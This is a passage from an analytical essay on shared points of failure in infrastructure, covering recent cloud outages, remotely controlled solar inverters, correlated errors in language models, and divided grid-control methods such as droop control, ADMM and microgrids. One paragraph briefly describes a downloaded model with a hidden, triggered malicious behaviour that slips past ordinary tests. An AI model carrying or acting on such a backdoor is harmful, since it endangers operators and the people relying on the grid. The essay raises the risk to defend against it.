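Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, also had second thoughts. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he observed that the Storm worm had infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, settings and updates. Running two systems costs more and leaves less expertise for each. Schneier also thought two products were little better than one, and that a mixed network could be less secure because an attacker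 needs a flaw in only one of its parts.

That last objection holds if an attacker who breaks into one machine can reach machines running a different product. Suppose every product has a 5% chance each year of a disastrous flaw. With one product, there is a 5% chance of losing everything. With two independent products, each on half of the machines, the chance that at least one fails rises to 9.75%, but the chance of losing everything falls to 0.25%. If an attacker can cross from one half to the other, the chance of losing everything is 9.75%, nearly double the risk with a single product. Office networks tend to allow such crossing. Solar panels on separate roofs don't need to exchange data with one another, so they are closer to the case where an attacker can't cross.

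### CrowdStrike, July 2024

Both sides of the monoculture debate had attackers in mind, but the largest test so far came from a mistake by CrowdStrike, a company whose software detects attacks on its customers' computers. CrowdStrike frequently sends out new detection rules, which the computers load automatically.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes how one of these updates failed. In February 2024 the company introduced a new type of rule with 21 fields, but the program that read the rules received only 20 values. The tests and the early rules accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never tried to read the missing value. In July a new rule required a particular value in that field, which made the program read past the end of its list and crash Windows. A separate checking program had approved the rule because, like the rule, it was written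 for 21 values.

CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update had crashed about 8.5 million machines by then. Hospitals postponed operations, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. Withdrawing the update did not repair those machines. Many crashed again each time they restarted, so staff had to go to each one and delete the file by hand. The number of machines online did not return to about 99% of its usual level until 29 July.

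The event supports Geer and colleagues in one respect, because diversity limited the damage. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* notes that Linux and Mac computers don't use the file and were not affected. The local differences Schneier described did not help this time. The crash did not depend on firewalls or settings, and it happened even though Windows had randomized its memory layout since 2007.

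Market share was also a poor guide to the danger. The update affected less than 1% of all Windows machines, but a disproportionate number belonged to organisations that run critical services. A regulator looking only for products with a 90% share would have missed CrowdStrike.

The outage doesn't refute Birman and Schneider's argument, though, because it shows only the harm from sharing a product. Nobody knows how many break-ins CrowdStrike's software had prevented on those 8.5 million machines. If their owners had used a dozen weaker products instead, they might have lost more in total to many small attacks that never made the news.

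Releasing updates in stages would also have limited the damage, much more cheaply than changing suppliers. CrowdStrike had sent this kind of update to everyone at once. If the faulty update had gone to 1% of the machines first, at most 85,000 would have crashed, and the company would probably have noticed within minutes. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases and lets customers choose when to accept updates. With staged releases, though, most customers wait longer for protection against a new attack.

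### Amazon, October 2025

The Amazon outage is a closer match for the question of whether dividing equipment helps when control stays in one place, because Amazon had divided the equipment and even the programs that ran it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives an unusually detailed account. (AWS is Amazon's cloud business, and DynamoDB is a database that many of its other services rely on.)

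Computers find DynamoDB through the internet's address system, DNS, which turns a name into the numerical addresses of servers. Amazon uses one program to write plans for which servers each name should lead to. Three copies of a second program put these plans into effect. The copies run independently in three separate zones. Late on 19 October, in Amazon's Northern Virginia region, they interfered with one another:

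1. One copy began to apply a plan, after checking that it was newer than the plan in use. It then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, a second copy applied a much newer plan and started to delete old ones.
3. The slow copy reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the newer plan with its old one. Its check was now out of date.
4. The second copy deleted that plan because it was so old, which left the main address without any servers.
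5. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state, so none of the three copies could apply another plan. Engineers had to repair it by hand.

This is close to a textbook example of a normal accident. The failure could happen only because two copies were working at the same time. Amazon ran the copies for safety and kept them in separate buildings, but they all changed the same record.

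Engineers restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours, but the knock-on failures took nearly twelve hours more to resolve. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost contact with many of them while DynamoDB was down. When it tried to reconnect to all of them at once, the attempts took so long that they expired before they finished, and the system kept adding new ones to the queue. Amazon had no established procedure for this. Later, automatic health checks kept removing working equipment from service because its network settings had not yet arrived, until engineers turned off automatic removal.

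ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) measured a disruption of more than 15 hours and lists Slack and Snapchat among the services it affected. The monitoring company Ookla received over 17 million problem reports about 3,500 organisations, according to *A single point of failure triggered the Amazon outage affecting millions*. (One person can file several reports, so this is not a count of users.)

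Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although changes were slow to reach Virginia. But some customers elsewhere still depended on Virginia. Users of Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service, could not run queries in any region for about an hour and a half if they signed in by a particular method, because the software looked up their user groups in Virginia. Customers could hardly have known about this dependence in advance.

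### Microsoft, November 2026

*The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's big outages mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems, and less to cyberattacks. In February, for example, a clean-up program at the network company Cloudflare misread an empty value as an instruction to remove everything and withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses. The most serious outage on the list began on 12 November, when Microsoft's email, Teams and many related services failed.

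Microsoft (2026) traced the failure to a Windows defect in a configuration that its email service used. The defect made gateway servers stop responding under heavy load. Three ordinary conditions coincided that day: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. As servers failed, the service automatically moved their traffic elsewhere, just as the load from a failed power line shifts to neighbouring lines and can overload them. Endicott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* that a containment system also failed.

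A Microsoft 365 outage reached 74 countries, and Microsoft blamed it on a bug that had been dormant since July (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). According to Haranas, the outage lasted over 24 hours and affected organizations including police departments, governments, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The Microsoft outage also caused physical harm far from any of the company's data centres. At a hotel in a German theme park, the office software failure blocked warnings about chlorine, and 15 guests were injured (Okunytė (2026), in *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital*).

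| | CrowdStrike, 2024 | Amazon, 2025 | Microsoft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported scale | 8.5 million machines | 3,500 organisations | 74 countries |
| What set it off | A new detection rule | Unlucky timing between two programs | High load on reduced capacity |
| Time the defect had been dormant | About five months | Not published | About four months |
| Recovery | About 99% within ten days | About 15 hours | Over 24 hours |

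Slashdot's *Microsoft's Global Outage May Be Worse Than Amazon's Or Crowdstrike's, Expert Says* (2026) reports one expert's view while the outage was still going on. No common measure exists for comparing the three outages. Microsoft's lasted longer than Amazon's, but CrowdStrike's is probably the better warning for infrastructure because its customers had to repair machines individually. An operator with 10,000 failed controllers in the field can't fix them by waiting for a supplier to restart a data centre.

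Staged releases would have helped much less with the Amazon and Microsoft failures. A defect that appears only under a rare combination of load and timing can go unnoticed during a trial of several days on 1% of the machines, and again when the software is running on all of them.

### Solar inverters with a remote connection

Inverters can fail together when they react the same way to high voltage, as Spain's rooftop inverters did. Many are also connected over the internet to their manufacturer's servers. Anyone who controls those servers, including an intruder, may be able to change the settings of every connected inverter or switch them all off.

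Remote access is the quickest way to fix a fault shared by many devices that are already on people's roofs. In Germany, engineers realised around 2011 that a large share of the country's solar systems would disconnect at the same moment if the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz. Adjusting more than 300,000 systems, largely by sending technicians to them, took years. In Hawaii in 2015, the manufacturer Enphase remotely changed the settings of about 800,000 small inverters in a single day so that they would stay connected during disturbances. However, a mistake in the new settings would have reached all of them just as quickly.

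In 2025 the consultancy DNV studied this risk for SolarPower Europe, a trade association. It found that more than a dozen manufacturers, Western as well as Chinese, each controlled well over 3 GW of inverters in Europe. DNV considered 3 GW enough to seriously affect the European grid, and continental operators hold fast reserves to cover a loss of that size. The European Solar Manufacturing Council used DNV's work to estimate that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Sungrow, together had remote access to 168 GW. On that estimate, at least one of them had access to 84 GW or more.

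These figures are best read as upper limits. Some owners never connect their inverters to the internet, and panels produce nothing at night. The Council also represents European manufacturers that compete with Huawei and Sungrow. But even at half power, 84 GW of panels would produce 42 GW, far more than the 3 GW reserve. Losing about 7% of that output at once would use up the reserve, which equals the full output of 600,000 rooftop systems of 5 kW each.

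There is little public evidence that anyone has used this access to do harm. Reuters reported in May 2025 that somebody in China had disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere the previous November, which led to a dispute between two suppliers, Deye and Sol-Ark. Reuters could not establish how many inverters were involved, but the incident shows that remote shutdown is possible in practice and that a commercial dispute could be enough to cause it.

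The European Union has mostly acted through general cybersecurity law. Its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers products with digital parts, including inverters. From September 2026, manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and from December 2027 they must meet the Act's main security requirements. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that would let the EU restrict high-risk foreign suppliers in critical sectors, including energy. The proposal needs approval from the European Parliament and national governments. Lithuania went further and barred suppliers from countries it considers a threat, including China, from remotely controlling solar, wind and battery sites above 100 kW.

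Restricting suppliers by country addresses the fear that a hostile government might order a shutdown, but it does little about accidents or intruders. If a European company took over all of Huawei's customers, one bad update could still disconnect tens of gigawatts. DNV found that Western manufacturers also exceed 3 GW, which suggests that how much capacity a company controls matters as well as its nationality.

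### The attack on Polish wind and solar sites

On 29 December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar sites in Poland, along with a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national cyber incident response team, reported a month later that the attack had damaged control and communication equipment at the wind and solar sites, some of it beyond repair, and that the network operators had lost their remote connection to the sites. The sites continued to generate electricity, and the heating plant kept running.

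Bier's model of a lone attacker who can hit only one target doesn't describe this attack. Generation was spread across 30 sites around the country, but the sites relied on similar equipment, so the attackers could treat them as a group.

It mattered that the turbines and panels could run without instructions from elsewhere. If they had needed a constant signal from a central controller, losing the connection would have stopped them all. Their total output was also modest, and CERT Polska concluded that the Polish grid would have remained stable even if every site had stopped. This is somewhat reassuring about attacks on this scale, but not about an attack through a manufacturer that can reach 84 GW.

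### AI models that make the same mistakes

AI models bought from different companies may still fail together. Suppose several companies train models to forecast electricity demand, and the available records contain hardly any severe winters. All the models may then underestimate demand in an exceptional freeze, even though the companies share no code. Language models have a similar problem on a larger scale, since developers train them on much the same books and websites and often use similar methods.

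Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough measurement of how often language models make the same mistakes, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

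| | 349 models | 71 models |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if models picked wrong answers at random | 13% | 33% |

When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also agreed more often, and on the smaller leaderboard accuracy had a larger effect than a shared company. By Kim and colleagues' regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both got wrong. If each were one standard deviation more accurate, the figure would be about 74%. An operator who buys the two best models on the market therefore gets less diversity than one who buys two mediocre ones.

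Models sold under different brand names can also be nearly identical. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. Two utilities could have bought these models from separate suppliers and still, in effect, have been using the same model.

However, two models could share wrong answers more often than random guessing would predict without having learned from the same data, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, including people. Faulty questions are a bigger problem. Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6.5% of the questions in the test behind the smaller leaderboard contain errors. When the answer key is wrong, good models that give the right answer appear to share a mistake. If a model misses 10% of the questions,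 such cases could make up a large part of its apparent errors, which may explain some of the agreement among the most accurate models.

Later studies found high agreement on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. If the three models have errors of equal size, the formula for pooled reserves implies that averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error by only 8%, compared with 32% if the correlation were 0.2. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

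Having several models vote doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often went to a wrong one.

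None of these studies tested models that control infrastructure. Thapa and colleagues describe how a bad forecast could lead to a bad decision about which power stations to run, after which protective equipment disconnects and the failure spreads. They also warn that one fault in a shared model could affect every operator that uses it. But only 23 of the 226 sources they reviewed dealt with failures spreading between systems, and they call the evidence sparse.

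Correlated AI errors in grid control are therefore plausible but undemonstrated. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because few operators yet let AI act on the grid in real time, and such failures have had little opportunity to occur. The measured correlations don't show how often grid models would fail together, since a model that answers legal questions and one that forecasts wind power have different data and tasks. Operators could test this directly and fairly simply by giving several suppliers' models the same recorded emergencies and counting how often they recommend the same unsafe action.

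If such errors do occur, they could be harder to spot than a crash. CrowdStrike's customers knew within minutes that something was wrong, but an AI adviser that underestimates demand by 5% still appears to work normally. If a second model gives the same figure, the operator may take that as confirmation.

### Running downloadable models locally

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download a model and run it on their own computers. A utility that does this doesn't depend on a provider's service. Haranas's list for 2026 includes several outages of Claude in August and one of Google's Gemini. A utility with its own copy of a model could have kept using it during all of them. The developer also can't change that copy without the utility's knowledge, so engineers can test each new version before they install it.

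What a local copy does not remove is any flaw in the model itself:

| Arrangement | Provider's service fails | Developer issues a bad update | Model has a hidden flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| All operators use one hosted model | All lose it | All get it, often at once | All have it |
| All run copies of one downloaded model | No effect | Only those that install it | All have it |
| Operators run different downloaded models | No effect | Fewer get it | Some have it, or more if the models share errors |

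A flaw in a downloaded model may also take longer to fix. The provider of a hosted model can correct it for every customer on the same day, but each operator of a downloaded model has to install the correction, and some won't. Other companies may have built products on the downloaded model without telling their customers which model the products contain. Thapa and colleagues note that tools for listing the components of an AI system are still immature, so an operator may be unable to find out whether it is using the flawed model.

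The flaw could be deliberate. Thapa and colleagues explain that a model with a hidden malicious behaviour can pass ordinary tests if they never include the situation that triggers the behaviour. Running the model locally doesn't help with that, but cutting it off from the internet and limiting what it can control would reduce the harm.

Concern about this has focused on China, whose developers make the best downloadable models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees called American companies' growing use of these models a security risk, as The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. They warned that removing the models later would take years and recommended keeping them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure while building up American alternatives.

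The comparison with Chinese inverters only partly fits downloaded AI models. A manufacturer with a live connection to an inverter can switch it off at any time, but the developer of a downloaded model has no such connection unless the operator creates one. Any harm therefore has to be in the model already or arrive with an update. The chairs' warning about removal applies more closely, because a utility that has built its procedures around one model will find it slow and expensive to replace, whoever made it.

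A ban would also leave utilities with fewer models to choose from. If they replaced several Chinese models with the one or two best American ones, they would be less exposed to the Chinese government but more likely to make the same mistakes as each other. Building up American open models, as recommended, could offset this if it produces several models that differ in their data and methods.

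## Dividing control without losing coordination

Buying different AI models does not by itself divide control, because someone still has to decide which equipment each model may operate and what happens when they disagree. Separate controllers can also make a system harder to run, as Spain's rooftop panels did in April 2025. Perrow recognized this difficulty long before control rooms used AI and thought it might have no good solution.

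### Perrow's dilemma

In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article written after *Normal Accidents*, Perrow returns to the conflict between central direction and local freedom. Only the people at the top can see the state of the whole system, but working out what is happening in an unexpected failure takes the operators closest to it. Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, to run one system both ways. He found that risky systems usually erred towards central control, since designers and managers tend to prefer central power. The only solution he saw was a massive redesign that would make the systems less efficient. Canada's reactors, for example, were reportedly more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient.

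AI weakens some of the assumptions behind this argument. A central program can read thousands of sensors at once and react faster than any operator, and a controller at a substation can use a model of the whole grid. But sensors cover only what somebody thought to measure. An AI system reading the panel at Three Mile Island would have received the same false signal about the relief valve as the operators did, though it might have detected sooner that other readings were inconsistent with that signal.

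Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI handles the kinds of uncertainty found in its training data but struggles with cascading failures that go beyond that data. They would therefore divide authority by task. AI would act alone where people are too slow, such as when balancing a grid within milliseconds. It would run steady operations under a supervisor who can override it, but would need a person's approval before restoring service or reconfiguring the network. In a crisis, people would set the goals and limits.

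This eases the dilemma a little, because the decisions that must be made quickly are often not the puzzling ones. The proposal is untested, though, and its approval rule could prevent repairs. If the person who must approve a restoration is in a distant control room and the storm has cut the connection, the local crew can't restore anything. How well a grid keeps working then depends on how much of its coordination relies on messages.

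### Droop control: responding to frequency

Generators have long shared sudden changes in demand without any messages, using a method called droop control. Each generator needs only its own measurement of the grid's frequency and a target output. When the frequency falls, a controller opens the steam or water valve a little further. The extra output is:

rated output × (fall in frequency / normal frequency) / droop

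A generator's droop is the percentage change in frequency that would move it through its full range of output. If the frequency of a 50 Hz grid falls by 0.1 Hz, or 0.2%, a generator with a 5% droop raises its output by 4% of its capacity (0.2% divided by 5%). A 100 MW generator therefore adds 4 MW, and a 300 MW generator with the same droop adds 12 MW. The two share the increase in proportion to their size, although neither has information about the other.

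This works because frequency is the same across a connected grid, apart from brief swings, and falls whenever supply is short anywhere on it. In Perrow's terms, frequency gives every local controller the one piece of central information it needs.

Droop control deliberately leaves the frequency slightly off target. If every generator tried to restore exactly 50 Hz, a generator whose meter read 49.99 Hz would keep raising its output while another whose meter read 50.01 Hz kept cutting. With droop, 1,000 MW of generators that must replace 40 MW of lost supply settle at about 49.9 Hz. A central system then adjusts their targets over the next few minutes to return the frequency to 50 Hz and shift output to cheaper plants.

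If communication fails, the grid loses only that later correction. The frequency stays slightly off, and the power may come from expensive plants or overload a line, because droop control is not based on cost or network limits. A generator already at full output also can't add power.

A bad local rule can still shut down many devices at once. The German solar systems that would all have disconnected at 50.2 Hz were also responding to frequency locally. Germany's later rules require new systems to reduce output gradually instead, by 40% for each hertz above 50.2 Hz. If 10 GW of panels follow the new rule, a rise to 50.3 Hz removes 400 MW, rather than the full 10 GW that would have been lost under the old one.

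### Agreeing on prices and border flows

Choosing the cheapest power stations across several areas takes more information than frequency can carry. A central program can do it if every area sends its costs and limits. Alternatively, each area can solve its own part and trade a few numbers with its neighbours until their plans match. A common procedure for this is the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM).

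Suppose area A has spare hydropower that it can export to area B, which burns gas. The first megawatt costs A $20 an hour, and each further megawatt costs 10 cents more than the last. In B, the first megawatt of imports saves $60 an hour, and each further megawatt saves 10 cents less. The areas start with a price of $30 and a proposed flow of zero, and then repeat these steps:

1. Each area works out the flow that suits it best at the current price. It counts a penalty of (ρ/2) × (its flow − the proposed flow)², which discourages it from moving too far from the last proposal. Here ρ is 0.1.
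2. The areas exchange their answers, and the average becomes the new proposed flow.
3. If B wants more than A offers, the price rises by ρ times half the gap. If A offers more, it falls by the same rule.

| Round | Price at the start | A offers | B wants | New proposed flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30.00 | 50 MW | 150 MW | 100 MW |
| 2 | $35.00 | 125 MW | 175 MW | 150 MW |
| 3 | $37.50 | 162.5 MW | 187.5 MW | 175 MW |
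| 4 | $38.75 | 181.3 MW | 193.8 MW | 187.5 MW |
| 8 | $39.92 | 198.8 MW | 199.6 MW | 199.2 MW |

A central operator who knew everything would choose a flow of 200 MW at a price of $40, which saves $4,000 an hour. The two areas reach the same result without revealing the cost of any power station, and neither can control the other's equipment. They achieve 94% of the saving early, once the flow reaches 150 MW.

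If the connection between A and B fails after the second round, A will be set to export 125 MW and B to import 175 MW. They need to agree in advance on a rule for this case, such as keeping to the last flow that both confirmed. Without one, the grid would be 50 MW short, and droop control would have to make up the difference. After that, each area could keep running its own plants but would gradually lose the savings from trade.

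The procedure has other weaknesses. It reliably finds the plan a central controller would choose when costs rise smoothly, as they do here. That condition fails when power stations must be either on or off, or when the model uses the full equations for alternating current, so the areas may settle on a worse plan or fail to agree. A large grid can need hundreds of rounds, and each round takes as long as its slowest area. ADMM limits how one area's error can reach another, but if B's software reports a false figure, A will still base its plan on it.

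### Islanding and microgrids

An area that can separate has some protection even when the signals it receives are wrong. A microgrid is a group of customers and generators, perhaps a hospital or a small town, that normally stays connected to the main grid but can run alone. Its controller measures voltage and frequency at the connection point, local demand, and the energy available from batteries and generators. When the main grid's voltage or frequency leaves a set range:

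1. The controller opens the breaker at the connection point.
2. At least one local unit starts to set the voltage and frequency, which the main grid did until then.
3. The controller disconnects less important customers until local supply can meet demand.
4. The generators share the remaining demand, usually by droop control.
5. When the main grid recovers, the controller matches its voltage, frequency and timing before closing the breaker.

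A hospital that uses 2 MW and has a 1 MW generator must shed at least 1 MW of load when it separates from the grid, or the generator will slow down and trip. If the wards, operating theatres and heating pumps need 800 kW, the generator can keep them running with 200 kW to spare. A battery has to supply the shortfall for the few seconds it takes to shed the load.

An island, a section of the grid cut off from the rest, can work without contact with a central controller if its sensors, breaker controls and list of priority customers are all on site. Islands usually fail for other reasons. The Czech island of July 2025 had far too little generation and collapsed at once. Ordinary solar inverters need an outside voltage to follow and switch off without one, partly to protect crews working on the lines, so a house with solar panels may still lose power in a blackout. An island that relies on gas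 generation also needs the pipeline to keep working.

Microgrids keep most of the savings from a large grid because they disconnect from it only when something goes wrong. As the break-even test showed, disconnecting for a few hours a year sacrifices very little of those savings. The main expense is the generating capacity each microgrid needs to run on its own, which a connected grid could have shared.

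### Tests of learned control

Learned controllers have improved on each kind of divided control in simulations, though these gains provide little information about failures. Wenqi Cui, Yan Jiang and Baosen Zhang at the University of Washington used reinforcement learning to replace the straight line of droop control with a curve. They restricted the neural network to curves in which the response always grows as the frequency moves further from normal, and proved that this keeps the modelled grid stable. Their controllers used only local measurements and outperformed the best straight-line droop in simulation. The restriction matters more than the improvement because it rules out a class of bad behaviour before anyone switches the controller on.

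Machine learning can also speed up ADMM. David Biagioni and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from the first few rounds the values on which the areas would settle. Feeding these predictions back into ADMM substantially cut the time to agreement on test grids of 14, 118 and 2,848 nodes. Each area still solved its own problem within its own limits, so a bad prediction could slow the process but could not produce an impossible instruction for a power station.

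Other designs split up the learning task but keep a central coordinator. In *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), Barbera de Mol and colleagues gave each region an agent that proposed how to reroute power, and a coordinating agent chose among the proposals. The system learned from fewer examples than the programs they compared it with and ended up performing better. This design makes a hard problem smaller, but it still has a single point of control, so if the coordinator fails, no agent chooses an action.

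Even agents that act entirely alone may share a weakness. Developers often train a team of agents together in one simulator, then let each respond to its own readings. The agents can then keep working if they lose their connection, but if the simulator models real equipment inaccurately, they may all have learned the same mistake. In the beta-factor model, running agents locally doesn't lower *b* unless their training differs too.

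An experiment on real equipment provides a check on the simulations, although its controllers were not learned. In 2020 Lukas Ortmann and colleagues compared ways of controlling voltage on a small distribution network. Simple local control regulated the voltage less well than was possible. A central optimiser broke the voltage limits because its model differed slightly from the real network. A controller that kept correcting itself using live voltage readings stayed within the limits. In a related experiment, inverters that exchanged data only with their neighbours also managed the task. Having more information did not help the central optimiser when its model was wrong, and a little communication between neighbours helped where local control alone was inadequate.

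Divided control can cost almost as little as central control, and a local response is faster because it does not have to wait for other controllers. There is much less evidence on how divided control handles failures. None of these tests subjected a national grid to months of damage, as happened in Ukraine.

### Ukraine's small generators

Russian strikes on Ukrainian substations in November 2022 cut off electricity to almost the whole country. Later attacks concentrated on power stations, then on gas production. In the winter of 2025–26, they targeted all of these together, along with the plants that heat cities. *Racing against the next winter* (2026), by the Polish research institute OSW, estimates that strikes that winter damaged or destroyed about 9 GW of generating capacity, more than half of what had been available before it.

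Ukraine responded by adding hundreds of small gas-fired generators, many of them cogeneration units, which supply heat as well as electricity. In December 2023 President Zelensky promised 1 GW of new flexible capacity by the next winter, and the target later grew to 4 GW. Estimates of how much Ukraine has built vary. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine promised 4 gigawatts of new power* collects several from January 2026, and the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026) published a higher one in February.

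| Date | Source of the figure | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, former head of the grid operator | 500–600 MW working |
| January 2026 | Deputy prime minister Oleksii Kuleba | 570 MW |
| January 2026 | Energy ministry | Up to 762 MW |
| February 2026 | Energy ministry, all units since the invasion | 1,400 MW, including 300 MW for owners' own use |
| July 2026 | Energy ministry, from regional data | About 1,800 MW installed |

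Some of these figures cover different things. The 762 MW is the capacity that the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine says companies commissioned in 2025 alone, and a unit can count as commissioned without running. Kudrytskyi lost his job in 2024 and has become a critic of the government, while the ministry has a reason to count generously. On either count, small gas plants could replace only about 6% to 16% of the 9 GW lost over the winter.

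Time was the biggest problem. NGL.media's *Cities of missed opportunities* (2026) tracked 137 donated cogeneration units and found that only 59% had gone into operation, some years after the programme began. A few cities connected theirs in two or three months. The state nuclear company needed 16 months to start one mobile plant, partly because equipment was missing, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Ukrainians freeze, donated energy equipment sits unused*. Towns had to commission a separate design for each site and get permits for gas, heat and electricity connections. Many had also lost their engineers to the army. A government tender for larger private plants stalled for eight months, and police detained its commission's chairman on corruption charges.

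Much depended on small things, as happened in two neighbouring towns. Zviahel got two units working in November 2025 for about 3 million hryvnias (roughly $70,000), and they now cover a quarter of its heating company's electricity needs. Berdychiv received five units and spent 15.6 million hryvnias, but by March 2026 none of them worked because the town had run out of money for the equipment that feeds them gas.

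The total cost was a bigger obstacle than the cost per unit. Importers brought in $1.7 billion of equipment over four years, enough for about 1.6 GW, at about $1.1 million per megawatt. Lviv spent 55 million hryvnias to install eight units worth 122 million, and servicing them costs another 12 million a year. Kudrytskyi calculated that Kyiv, which uses up to 2,000 MW on a frosty day, would need about 800 units of 2.5 MW each, at a cost close to the city's entire annual budget. Its water supply, hospitals, boiler houses and electric transport alone would need about 200.

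Small generators are better used to power essential services such as heating and water. A heating company needs fairly little electricity to run its pumps, but without it thousands of homes go cold even if the boilers have gas. Zviahel's director said that districts with a working unit kept their heating through power cuts. *In Ukraine, distributed renewables foil Russia's assaults* (Hockenos, 2026) describes a suburb of Mykolaiv where a small off-grid solar field has kept the taps running.

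The evidence for whole cities is weaker. Euromaidan Press' *Kyiv misses its deadline as Zhytomyr shows how to outlast Russian strikes* reports that on 11 January 2026 Kyiv had emergency blackouts while Zhytomyr, which had invested in small units, kept power longer and avoided a citywide blackout. But Kyiv is many times larger and a more important target, and nobody has shown that the two cities suffered comparable damage. Zhytomyr had also halved its gas use over a decade and cut its water company's electricity use by 27%, so it had less demand to meet.

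Even so, on several occasions that winter about 6,000 of Kyiv's 11,000 apartment blocks lost their heating for days, affecting some 2 million people. Russia destroyed the Darnytska heat and power plant in early February, leaving about 1,100 blocks with no source of heat. Crews drained the pipes to stop them freezing, but many burst when hot water returned. On 31 January, cascading outages spread across seven regions and into Moldova. Kyiv missed its December 2025 deadline for 100 MW of cogeneration. Dzerkalo Tyzhnia, a Ukrainian newspaper, later reported that about 60 MW of a planned 200 MW was running.

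*Lessons from last winter* (Stubbe, Usenko and Zachmann, 2026) notes that Ukraine's power system as a whole did not collapse. Connections to the European grid were much of the reason. OSW reports that Ukraine imported 1.26 million megawatt-hours in February, an average of nearly 1.9 GW. That is more than all the small gas plants could have produced at full output, even on the ministry's count. Ukraine got through the winter by importing power as well as by dividing its own generation, so its experience is a poor argument for cutting large grids into separate ones. *Holding the Grid* (2026), an account of the war by the Ukrainian think tank DiXi Group, recommends adding small plants while keeping the large ones.

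The benefit of dividing a target also depends on the attacker's weapons. Supporters of the programme argue that hundreds of small plants would take hundreds of accurate strikes to destroy. That many strikes would be difficult with missiles, which are scarce, but Russia aimed more than 7,000 drones at the grid operator's facilities alone between 1 January and 24 February. OSW points out that drones generally carry too little explosive to destroy a large plant. Small units, such as generators in shipping containers, may be targets that these cheap weapons can destroy. However, Ukraine would lose only a few megawatts with each hit, and small units are easier to hide.

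The small gas plants also share a fuel supply. Strikes in October 2025 temporarily cut Ukraine's gas production by 40–60%. Imports and stored gas prevented a general shortage, but a few hundred generators on one gas network are less independent than they look on a map.

Ukraine commissioned another 389 MW of gas-fired capacity between March and July 2026, according to its Ministry of Energy, about a quarter of the 1.5 GW of small plants it had planned to add before the next winter. Focus, citing an article in Foreign Policy, reports that Kudrytskyi called the programme a failure in November. That seems fair about the pace, since small generators can hardly save a grid when so many are still waiting for a gas connection, but it doesn't show that building the ones already running was a mistake.

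### What real separation requires

Ukraine's difficulties were mostly with equipment and staff. Where AI runs the equipment, an area that looks separate may still depend on the centre in less visible ways. To be truly separate, it needs different software, the authority to disconnect, and practice at running alone.

Ten microgrids with the same controller can fail together, and a second AI model used as a backup may share the first one's errors. A different kind of backup is more dependable, such as droop control and fixed limits on a device with its own sensors. The AI can then look for savings within those limits but cannot change them. Sharma and Pursiainen point to international guidance that already covers non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment.

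Diverse equipment is slower to repair. In Ukraine, DiXi Group found that standard repair kits and interchangeable parts sped up recovery more than extra money did. A country with twenty kinds of generator needs twenty sets of spares. The sensible compromise is to standardise connectors, voltages and spare parts while varying the control software and its update dates. This won't always be possible, because manufacturers often sell the machine and its software together.

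An area with its own generator can still lose power under a centrally scheduled cut. Ukraine changed its rules in 2026 so that scheduled power cuts would no longer apply to a line where local generation supplies at least 80% of users, according to Ukrinform's *Users with distributed generation to be exempted from power outage schedules*. Control software should likewise let an area disconnect from the grid without a central command. Otherwise, a fault in the central system can keep the area attached to a failing grid. Local equipment should also be able to reject harmful commands, such as a remote order to switch off every inverter at once.

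However, letting areas disconnect freely can harm their neighbours. If an area that exports 500 MW disconnects at the first sign of trouble, it protects itself but leaves its neighbours 500 MW short. Northern Virginia's data centres caused the opposite problem, excess supply, when they removed demand. Areas therefore need to agree beforehand on the voltage and frequency limits at which they may separate, and those limits should be wide enough that ordinary disturbances don't split the grid.

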